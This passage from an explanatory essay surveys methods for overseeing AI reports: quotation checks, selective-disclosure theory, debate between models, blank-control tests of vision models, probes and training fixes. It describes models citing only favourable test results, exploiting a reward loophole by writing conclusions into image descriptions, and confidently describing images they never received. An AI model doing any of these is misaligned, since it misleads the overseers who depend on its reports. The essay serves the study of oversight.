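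Rates from other studies vary more, partly because researchers prompted the models and checked the quotations in different ways. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models extracted parents' concerns from interview transcripts. The share of verbatim quotations ranged from 25.0% for one model before fine-tuning to 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the test set was small and the instructions didn't ask for exact copying. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), software checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them in the source. Some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently.

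So a failed check doesn't prove the model invented anything. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening of a legal provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. A simple search would treat this as a fabrication, though lawyers quote the same way. The project's software therefore looks for each fragment on its own and puts such quotations in a separate category.

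A quotation that omits text could leave out the word "not". Even an unbroken quotation can reverse the meaning of its source, since "evidence of pneumonia" appears word for word in "no evidence of pneumonia". Software that shows the surrounding sentence along with the quotation makes these errors easy to spot.

A more common problem is that the quotation is real but supports only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". Its quotation included the recommendation to counsel and the dose, but not the 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues used another model to judge whether the quotations for each claim supported the whole claim. That model agreed closely with two human annotators, both members of the research team. The table gives results for six of the models.

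| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Claims with full support somewhere in the sections the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

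The last column suggests that the stronger models had usually read the missing evidence but hadn't quoted it. Telling the models that their quotations must support every point narrowed the gap for most of them but didn't close it. These were favourable conditions, because a language model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the researchers knew the answers were there.

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) found a weaker connection between quotations and answers. Four language models read the public records of 16 synthetic companies and answered questions about their private affairs, citing exact quotations. Among correct answers whose quotations were all verbatim, the quotations established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 30% for Gemma 4, 27% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 3% for Llama 3.1 8B. One model, for example, answered that no funding round was in preparation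 and cited a sentence about last year's accounts. The share rose to between 48% and 90% after Al Ameen added articles that stated many of the answers plainly. Without those articles, the records contained little support for the answers, but the models quoted something anyway.

Al Ameen's explanation is that a language model produces an answer and its quotation together, and nothing forces the answer to depend on the quotation. Al Ameen instead built a program that extracts exact passages and computes answers from them by fixed rules, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The program produced only 54 such answers to 2,048 questions. Of the 45 that could be scored, 42 were right. The program could still misuse an accurate quotation. An early version took a sentence about salary letters going to "around 400 of the team" and concluded that the company had 400 employees, when it had 450.

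### When every quotation is true

If an agent runs a test ten times and quotes only the three passing results, every quotation will pass the check, but the reader will still be misled. An economic argument suggests that a suspicious reader can prevent this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose a used-car seller has an inspection report with a score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. She can show the report or withhold it, but she can't forge it. Buyers pay one dollar for each point they expect the car to have.

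1. If buyers assume that a car without a report is average, they offer $50 for it. Every seller with a score above 50 then does better by showing her report.
2. Buyers realise that silent sellers have scores between 0 and 50, so they lower their offer to $25.
3. Sellers with scores between 25 and 50 now show their reports, the offer for silence falls to $12.50, and so on.

The process ends only when buyers assume that any seller who doesn't disclose a score has a 0, and by then every seller with a higher score has disclosed it. A reader of the agent's report could likewise assume that any test result it didn't quote was a failure. An agent that wanted her to believe a test had passed would then have to quote the result, so she could infer that the tests it left out had failed.

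The argument holds only if the reader knows the evidence exists. Suppose only three sellers in four have a report, a kind of case the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Sellers with scores below 33.3 can now stay silent. They make up a third of the sellers with reports, or 25% of all sellers, and their average score is 16.7. Another 25% have no report, and their average is 50. Buyers can't tell these two equal groups apart, so they offer $33.30, the average of 16.7 and 50. No seller with a lower score gains by disclosing it.

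Models often leave something out of a report because they didn't detect it, so an omission alone doesn't show whether a model missed something or withheld it. UniRG-CXR's reports left out some clinically significant findings, and nothing suggests that it withheld them. The input record helps by showing which documents and results the model received, but it can't show whether the model detected what was in them.

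Disclosure must also be easy for the sender, but a model can't quote a whole guideline in a short answer. And the reader has to know which way the sender is biased to tell which omissions to suspect. Every car seller wants a high price, but a model might favour the user's hypothesis in one case and the diagnosis most common in its training data in another.

Suspicion can also mislead when silence is normal. When Al Ameen's questions asked whether something was secretly under way, the true answer for most of the companies was no. Companies seldom publish denials of things that aren't happening, so a reader who took every silence as an admission would usually have been wrong. Suspicion would have been right in one record, where a finance chief tells an interviewer that there is nothing to announce about raising capital while the company is preparing a funding round.

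### Having a second model quote back

An overseer can ask an opponent to find what a report omits instead of guessing. Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that competition between interested parties can make up for a reader who isn't suspicious enough. In AI research this idea became debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In an early version by Irving and colleagues in 2018, the judge saw only the individual pixels of an image that the debaters revealed, which are the closest equivalent to verbatim quotations.

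Later experiments used reading comprehension questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could quote the story, and the judge could question them before assigning a probability to each answer. With people in all three roles, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

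*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and added software that searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges had instructions not to trust unverified quotations. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same marking system for its reading questions and also tested mathematics, coding and logic.

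Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise these studies and note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better. That makes debate less impressive as a test of reasoning, but an overseer who worries about omissions wants this retrieval. Quotations have limits, though, and the prompts for the 2023 experiment described its questions as hard to answer from a short quotation but easy for anyone who understood the whole story.

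Elasky and colleagues tested debate where the judge could see everything, so there were no quotations to check. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with the proposer alone, adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, though in one of these a simpler prompt halved the gain. It made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

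Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For a report with quotations, a second model could similarly be given the same record and asked for the passage that counts most strongly against the conclusion. Software could confirm that the passage exists, and the overseer would have one more passage to read. This wouldn't help if both models had misread the passage, which is more likely if they are copies of each other.

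The judge may matter as much as the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave some AI judges a starting belief and told them to revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. The finding in its title seems to conflict with the 2024 result, in which model judges gained 28 points, but those judges started without having read the story and had no assigned belief to give up. An overseer who uses a small model to read reports should therefore test whether the model revises its judgment when a verified quotation contradicts it.

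## Testing whether a reported observation depends on the input

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a guideline, but it can't search an X-ray for the word "opacity" in the same way. An overseer can still test whether an AI system's report of an opacity depends on the X-ray at all, using a method that settled a dispute between physicists in the 1920s.

Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about which light elements break up when alpha particles hit them. Both laboratories counted the fragments by eye. A fragment that struck a coated screen made a faint flash, and an observer in a dark room counted the flashes through a microscope. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes in experiments where Rutherford's group found almost none. In 1927 Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and took charge of the counting. Without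 telling the assistants, he alternated between letting the particles through and blocking them. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

The assistants may have been reporting honestly. According to Brewer and Lambert, expectation has the most influence when a stimulus is unclear, as a faint flash in the dark is. The assistants reported as many flashes with the particles blocked, so their counts were no evidence about the elements. Chadwick could establish this without finding out what they had experienced, or whether belief had altered their perception or only their judgment. Wood had discredited N-rays with much the same test.

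A test like Chadwick's is a blank control, in which the experimenter removes the thing supposedly observed and checks whether the report changes. She can also alter it instead. If the report stays the same, it didn't depend on what she removed or altered. The experimenter doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside the observer, so the test works equally well on a physicist's assistant and a neural network.

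### Questions about images that were never sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran a blank control on vision-language models. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and paintings. They sent each question without an image and didn't mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer pointed out the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted an answer that did neither as a "mirage", their term for a confident description of an image that the model never received.

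The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray, it wrote a complete report, with findings of a normal-sized heart and clear lungs and an impression of no acute abnormality. For a tissue slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

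Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. For each model and benchmark they calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Part of this is luck, because the score does not correct for chance. On VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, the questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 75% with the images, it could guess at random without them and still keep about two-thirds of its accuracy.

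The wording of the questions also gives away some answers, so chance doesn't explain everything. To measure this, the researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. It had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers rather than anything about a patient's lungs, and radiologists who hadn't studied those patterns were at a disadvantage. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model's descriptions come from its images.

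The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which suggests that the filter biased the remaining set. It removed questions whose wording points to the right answer but left many whose wording points to a wrong one. The filtered score therefore understates how much GPT-5.1 gets from images, while the original score overstated it.

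GPT-5.1 also did worse on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. They suggest that a model uses some patterns in the question only when it treats the image as present. But the added instruction might have lowered accuracy for another reason, for instance by making the model's answers more cautious. Either way, asking a model to guess underestimates how well it can answer without the image.

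### Whether the prompt misled the models

One objection is that the prompts implied there was an image. A question about the fracture "visible in this chest X-ray" presupposes an X-ray, and the benchmark prompts went further. The VQA-RAD prompt, for example, told the model it had received a radiology image and demanded a very short answer. A student who has to answer every exam question will also guess when a figure is missing. The benchmark results therefore reflect the questions more than the models' honesty.

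The objection is weaker for Phantom-0, where the models were free to say that they had no image. Even so, the prompt had a large effect. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than when accessed directly, but adding a line that falsely stated there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

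That line also appeared in an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Overall, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and some of those diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, would need urgent treatment. A hospital's software could easily produce such a prompt by accident. If it writes that an X-ray is attached and the upload then fails, the physician may receive a report on an X-ray that the model never got.

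The objection does limit what can be concluded about ordinary use. A model that can write "clear lungs" without an X-ray may still rely on the X-ray when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. One way to reduce the problem is to send a blank image, so that something is attached, as the prompt implies. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this with all-black images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. In 74% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered as if the black image supported the question. However, the questions were still worded as if there was something to see.

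### Changing one detail

A test with an altered image avoids even that assumption. The model receives a real picture and a fair question, and only one detail in the picture differs from what the model would predict.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were asked how many legs each of 91 animals had. An image generator had added a leg to each animal, so the birds had three and the mammals five. The models had answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but they were right about the altered animals 2.12% of the time. The test also included altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Across all seven kinds of picture, 75.7% of the answers matched the familiar, unaltered version.

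The experiment resembles Bruner and Postman's with trick playing cards, but their students adapted after seeing two or three trick cards. Showing the models examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, didn't help, and some models responded that the examples might not be valid.

Some of the errors may have come from difficulty seeing the details rather than from expectation. Chessboards and flags require counting many small things, and people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, depending on the task. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test, using mostly small counts. They made 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary version and one in which they had changed the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. People chose the right answer for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered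 ones, so the changes were easy to see.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the errors, 77% gave the usual number for that animal or object, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over several numbers. The models gave the usual number much more often when the researchers had removed a part (64–67% of the time) than when they had added one (22–36%). A medical model with the same tendency might describe a normal gallbladder in a patient who has had it surgically removed.

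Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to whether a model's answer depends on the image, because a model can recognise a dog and give the usual number of legs without counting them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images.

The problem persisted in models from 2026, though it's hard to say how much it had shrunk. The rise from 2.12% to 49.5% is between different models tested on different pictures, and Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models four answers to choose from for each question. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they averaged 46.8%. The researchers also switched off reasoning in their main test. When they switched it on in four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.8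 percentage points. Warning models that some images had been altered raised it by 4.3 points. We can't tell from either experiment how the strongest current models would do if they could reason at length and use software to crop and enlarge the image. In Vo and colleagues' study, the model o4-mini became more accurate the longer it worked with such tools, but it used them on only about 30% of the questions.

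### What probes of internal states can detect

If an image shows five legs and a model reports four, the model may not have detected the extra leg, or it may have detected it and answered "four" anyway. Researchers can investigate which happened by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal states. If the probe predicts the fact correctly for new images, the states must contain information about it.

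Vo and colleagues trained probes to read the number of legs from the output of the models' image encoders. The probes were right 95.26% of the time, so the encoders had usually preserved the extra leg and the mistake arose later. But a probe can learn to extract information that the language model doesn't use, so its accuracy shows only that the information is available.

Alzahrani and colleagues looked for signs that models used the altered part of an image by measuring attention to it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the position that produces the answer gave that part 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers then increased that attention without changing the image. Accuracy in 14 open models rose by an average of only 3.3 points, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. The gain is evidence that the models had information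 they weren't using, but most of the errors remained.

A probe might also help with the harder problem of telling whether a particular description came from the image when the model had one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried this with two open models in *Mirage Probes*. A description alone doesn't show whether the image contributed to it, so they estimated this by asking each question with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the description given with the image a likely mirage. If the model objected when the image was missing, they labelled that description genuine. They also paraphrased each question and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a likely mirage and the other didn't, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

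Most probes that used only the run with the image did modestly well. On one set of internal states, simple probes trained on the paired questions were right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that used the difference between the states with and without the image did far better, reaching 97.4% for one model on VQA-RAD. Some of that success may be circular, because the researchers also made the labels by comparing the two runs. And anyone who has run the model without the image can compare the two reports directly, with no access to internal states.

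Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage: the model either ignores the image and infers the answer from the question's wording, or answers from something like a false image that it builds internally. They infer this from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording contains few clues to the answer. They present the idea as a hypothesis because they haven't tested whether changing the model's internal states changes its answers. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would address only the first kind.

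### How many false reports a true one comes with

An overseer who reads "opacity" usually wants to know how likely it is that the patient has one. The report's value as evidence depends equally on how often the model reports an opacity in X-rays that contain one and how often it reports one in X-rays that don't. Reporting an opacity in 90% of the X-rays that contain one is not enough to make the model's reports reliable, since Pettersson's assistants also reported plenty of flashes when there were real ones to see.

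The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

likelihood ratio = P(report | opacity) / P(report | no opacity)

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 20% of the hospital's X-rays contain an opacity, the odds beforehand are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the model also reports an opacity in 60% of the X-rays without one, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, the odds rise to 0.375, and the probability of an opacity rises to 0.375 / 1.375, or 27%. If that 60% were 5%, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to 82%. The table shows the counts these invented figures give for 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 contain an opacity.

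| | Model that reports an opacity in 60% of X-rays without one | Model that reports an opacity in 5% of X-rays without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports of an opacity | 180 | 180 |
| False reports of an opacity | 480 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 1.5 | 18 |
| Probability of an opacity after a report | 27% | 82% |
| Probability of an opacity when the model reports none | 6% | 3% |

The last row shows that the first model isn't useless. When it reports no opacity, the probability falls from 20% to 6%, so the hospital learns more from its silence than from its reports. A model that reported opacities equally often in both kinds of X-ray would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the assistants in Vienna, and the probability would stay at 20% whatever it wrote. (The calculation also assumes that the model hadn't already taken the 20% into account when it decided what to write. If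 it had, the hospital would be counting that figure twice.)

The hospital has to measure the second rate on X-rays that have no opacity but are otherwise like those it receives. Blank images can't replace these X-rays, because a model might reject every blank image and still report opacities in 60% of clear lungs. A model might also describe clear lungs whenever the image is missing, as GPT-5 did, and so appear never to invent an opacity. A test with blank images can quickly catch a model that isn't using its input, but passing it doesn't establish the likelihood ratio.

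Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the model reported an opacity in 5 of 100 clear X-rays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Even if the hospital knew the 90% figure exactly, the probability that a reported opacity is real could range from 67% to 91%.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. In ordinary training, the model sees an image and a question, and the algorithm penalises it for giving the correct answer a low probability. A model that ignores the image can do nearly as well on this measure as one that uses it. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image. The difference in average penalty between the best possible model that ignores images and the best possible model that uses them is:

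H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is given what comes after the bar. I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for questions worded that way, a system that ignores the image loses 1 bit of information per question. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it loses 0.47 bits, and if all of them are, it loses nothing.

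Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it fills in the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to ask about images that show something noteworthy, which might explain why Gemini 3 Pro so often described imaginary patients as ill.

Their remedy, TIDE, adds such cases to the training data. First, the part that passes image features to the language model learns to match questions with the right images. Then they train the language model on each question four times: with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response is to decline to answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions, averaged over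 four training runs.

| Image supplied | Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages on blank images but reduced them much less on wrong images of the same kind. It also made the model refuse many questions that it should have answered. The balance between mirages and wrongful refusals varied from run to run. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages on unsuitable images fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions. The absolute mirage rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge flagged many responses that human annotators accepted. But the annotators agreed with its ranking of the versions they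 checked.

In another experiment, they trained a version of the model on valid and blank images only. It never produced a mirage on a blank image, but it did so on 91.6% of the wrong images, far more often than the original model. It had learned to recognise blanks without learning to check whether an image supports the answer. A developer who relied on blank controls alone could therefore make the underlying problem worse without noticing. Training the model to refuse unanswerable text questions didn't solve the problem either, as the mirage rate was still 77.3% across the three kinds of unsuitable image.

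Such training can't prevent some mix-ups. If the hospital's software sends the model another patient's X-ray and a question about whether it shows an opacity, the model can answer correctly for that image but about the wrong person, and the image may not reveal the mistake. Only the input record can show whose X-ray the model received, so the hospital has to check the file against the patient's identity before the model sees it.

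### Training perception and reasoning separately

Declining to answer helps when the image doesn't contain enough information. For images that do, developers have tried to make the model's descriptions more reliable by training it to describe the image separately from training the reasoning that follows.

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a model write a description of an image, then its reasoning, then an answer. Afterwards they give the same model the question and the description without the image, and reward the description if the model answers correctly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this extra reward averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for one trained on the same data but rewarded only for its final answers.

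The reward has a loophole because it depends only on whether the second attempt succeeds, and a separate format reward checks only the layout. If the model has already worked out the answer, the easiest way to earn the reward is to put the answer into the description, so that the findings include the conclusion they were supposed to support. If the question is whether the patient has pneumonia, for example, a description that mentions an opacity in the right lower lobe might lead to the correct answer, but one that ends "consistent with pneumonia" almost certainly will.

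If someone asks what number a dial shows, an accurate description should include the answer. Including the answer is a problem when it goes beyond what is visible, because training would then favour descriptions that already contain an inference.

Li and colleagues measure something related, the language shortcut rate, which is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly although another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't reach the correct answer from the description. The extra reward lowered the average rate only slightly, from 10.4% to 9.4% for a smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger one, and on some benchmarks the rate rose. More importantly, a description that contains the answer would pass this test. The rate would fall if models described images better or if they wrote more conclusions into their descriptions, so we can't tell from it whether the loophole matters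 in practice.

*Perception Before Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to describe the image accurately, without rewarding the description for leading to the answer. The description earns reward for matching the image, as measured by a separate image-and-text network, and for including keywords from a stronger model's description. A second stage rewards correct answers. This method scored 76.0% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Training perception and reasoning together scored 72.7%, and training only reasoning scored 73.9%.

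Their model instead padded its descriptions to collect more of the reward, until the researchers penalised length. Average response length then fell from about 486 to 359 units, and accuracy rose. Conclusions could still get into the descriptions in two ways. The stronger model wrote its description while answering the same question, so some of its keywords may reflect the answer. In the second stage, the reward for a correct answer also applied to the whole response, including the description.

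*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a separate description. Instead, it sorts the sentences of the model's reasoning by running a small blank control on each one:

visual dependence = log P(sentence | image, question, earlier text) − log P(sentence | white image, question, earlier text)

A sentence scores high if it is much more probable given the real image than given a white one. The method classifies high-scoring sentences as perception and the rest as reasoning, which agreed with a GPT model's labels 76.2% of the time. Calling every sentence reasoning would have done nearly as well, with 68.6% agreement.

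The score also differs slightly from what an overseer needs, because it measures how much a word depends on the image rather than whether the word reports an observation. If a model goes straight from the image to "pneumonia", the word may get a high score even though it is an inference. If the model has already written "opacity", a second mention may get a low score because it will be probable even with a white image.

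Yoon and colleagues then reward each sentence by how much it and the sentences after it raise the model's probability for the correct answer, comparing perception sentences only with each other and reasoning sentences only with each other. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.9%, compared with 52.2% when the sentences weren't sorted into these two types and 52.3% when they were sorted at random. The reward could also encourage early conclusions, because stating an answer raises its probability more than most other sentences do.

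The accuracy gains in these three papers don't show whether the descriptions became better evidence, because a model can become more accurate while putting more of its conclusion into the description. A developer could check for this by counting how often descriptions name the answer before and after training. She could also remove much of the incentive to name the answer by having the model describe the image before it receives any question, then rewarding the description for helping with several different questions. Writing "pneumonia" might help with one question, but it wouldn't help with a question about the ribs.

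## Whether a model knows what it read and what it supplied

An overseer could ask a model to label each statement by source instead of training it to keep conclusions out of its descriptions. An X-ray model might label one finding as coming from the new image, another from the old report, and a third from general medical knowledge. Such labels help only if the model can distinguish what it received from what it added. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human memory for decades.

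### How people tell perception from imagination

In psychology, reality monitoring means working out whether one perceived something or only imagined it. According to the theory Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed, a memory isn't labelled with its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* describes the main cues. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

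On this theory even "I saw it" is an inference, and it can go wrong when perception is faint or imagination is vivid. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Cheves Perky showed people dim pictures of objects while they described those objects, and they mistook the pictures for something they had imagined. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* reports an experiment in which some people made the opposite mistake and said they had seen a stimulus when there was none. They had rated their mental images as more vivid than people who answered correctly did.

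### The word-pair test

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to produce the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" (given to it) or "internal" (its own).

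When the question came straight after the pair, every model identified all of its own words correctly. But the models could look back and see whether the second word had been missing, and most leaned towards answering "internal" anyway, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The models did less well with supplied words, often because they had miscopied them. When a model replaces a supplied word with another, it is unclear where the new word came from. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words when it had to do the whole task in one reply.

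In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them, and the result reversed. Without feedback, they answered correctly for 76% of the words they were given but only 38% of their own.

These figures don't show that the models remembered supplied words better, because a model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. To separate memory from bias, the researchers calculated a standard measure called d′:

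d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model says "internal" equally often for both kinds of word, d′ is 0, whatever its bias. Most of the models scored close to 0, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart. They mostly guessed "external", and one version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a d′ of about 2 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. An unbiased model with a d′ of 2 would classify about 84% of each kind of word correctly.

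This bias is worse for an overseer than the opposite one would be, because the model presents its own additions as input. People have a similar bias with the same word pairs. Feedback after each answer didn't reliably help the models, and Gemma 3 12B started systematically getting the answers the wrong way round. Across the second experiment, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

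The test may make models look worse than they are. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default setting, and if a conversation grew longer than that, the model could no longer read the early pairs. They also didn't test any models near the current frontier. In any case, an overseer doesn't need to ask a model which words it wrote, because ordinary chat software stores each message with its sender.

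### When reading and remembering give the same text

The stored conversation helps less when the model could have answered without reading the document. Suppose a clinic gives a model a published guideline and asks for the recommended dose. The model gives the right dose, but it may have learned the guideline during training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text can be identical whether the model read the dose or remembered it, so checking the answer against the document can't reveal which happened. The difference matters when the guideline changes, because a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old dose.

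They looked for a difference inside the model instead:

1. They ran the model on the same query with a passage in the context and without it.
2. At selected layers, they subtracted the internal state at the last position without the passage from the state with it.
3. They reduced each difference to one number, which measured how far it pointed in the direction along which such differences varied most.
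4. A simple classifier used these numbers, along with a few measures of how the output had changed, to predict whether the passage came from the model's training data.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across nine models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods that used only the probability of the text.

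The measure indicates whether the model has probably seen a passage before, but not whether it used that memory in a particular answer, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A model can answer from the supplied text of a guideline it has seen before, and it can answer from memory when a passage is new but resembles something it learned.

Even the narrower result is uncertain, because the "seen" and "unseen" passages differ in age. The main dataset, WikiMIA, takes the seen passages from older Wikipedia pages and the unseen ones from newer pages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) separated them with a classifier that used word counts and no language model. It recognised 94.7% of the older passages while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. A classifier that uses a model's internal states could be picking up the same differences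 in wording. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic and still found a signal, but matching topics doesn't remove clues to the date. Das and colleagues also note that the dataset suits models trained between 2017 and 2023. Seven of the nine models are versions of Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024 and may have been trained on some of the "unseen" pages. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the measure did no better than chance.

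A more direct approach is to leave the model only one source for its answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) first tested whether a model could recall a name without the Wikipedia passage that contained it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to rely on the passage. Probes of the model's internal states told the two cases apart with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, whereas classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67.

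A probe could do well on this test by detecting familiar names, since all the names the model had to recall were familiar and none of those it had to read were. But the probes also worked on a benchmark in which the context contradicts what the model learned in training, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model's states seem to contain information about where an answer came from, at least when there is only one source or the sources disagree.

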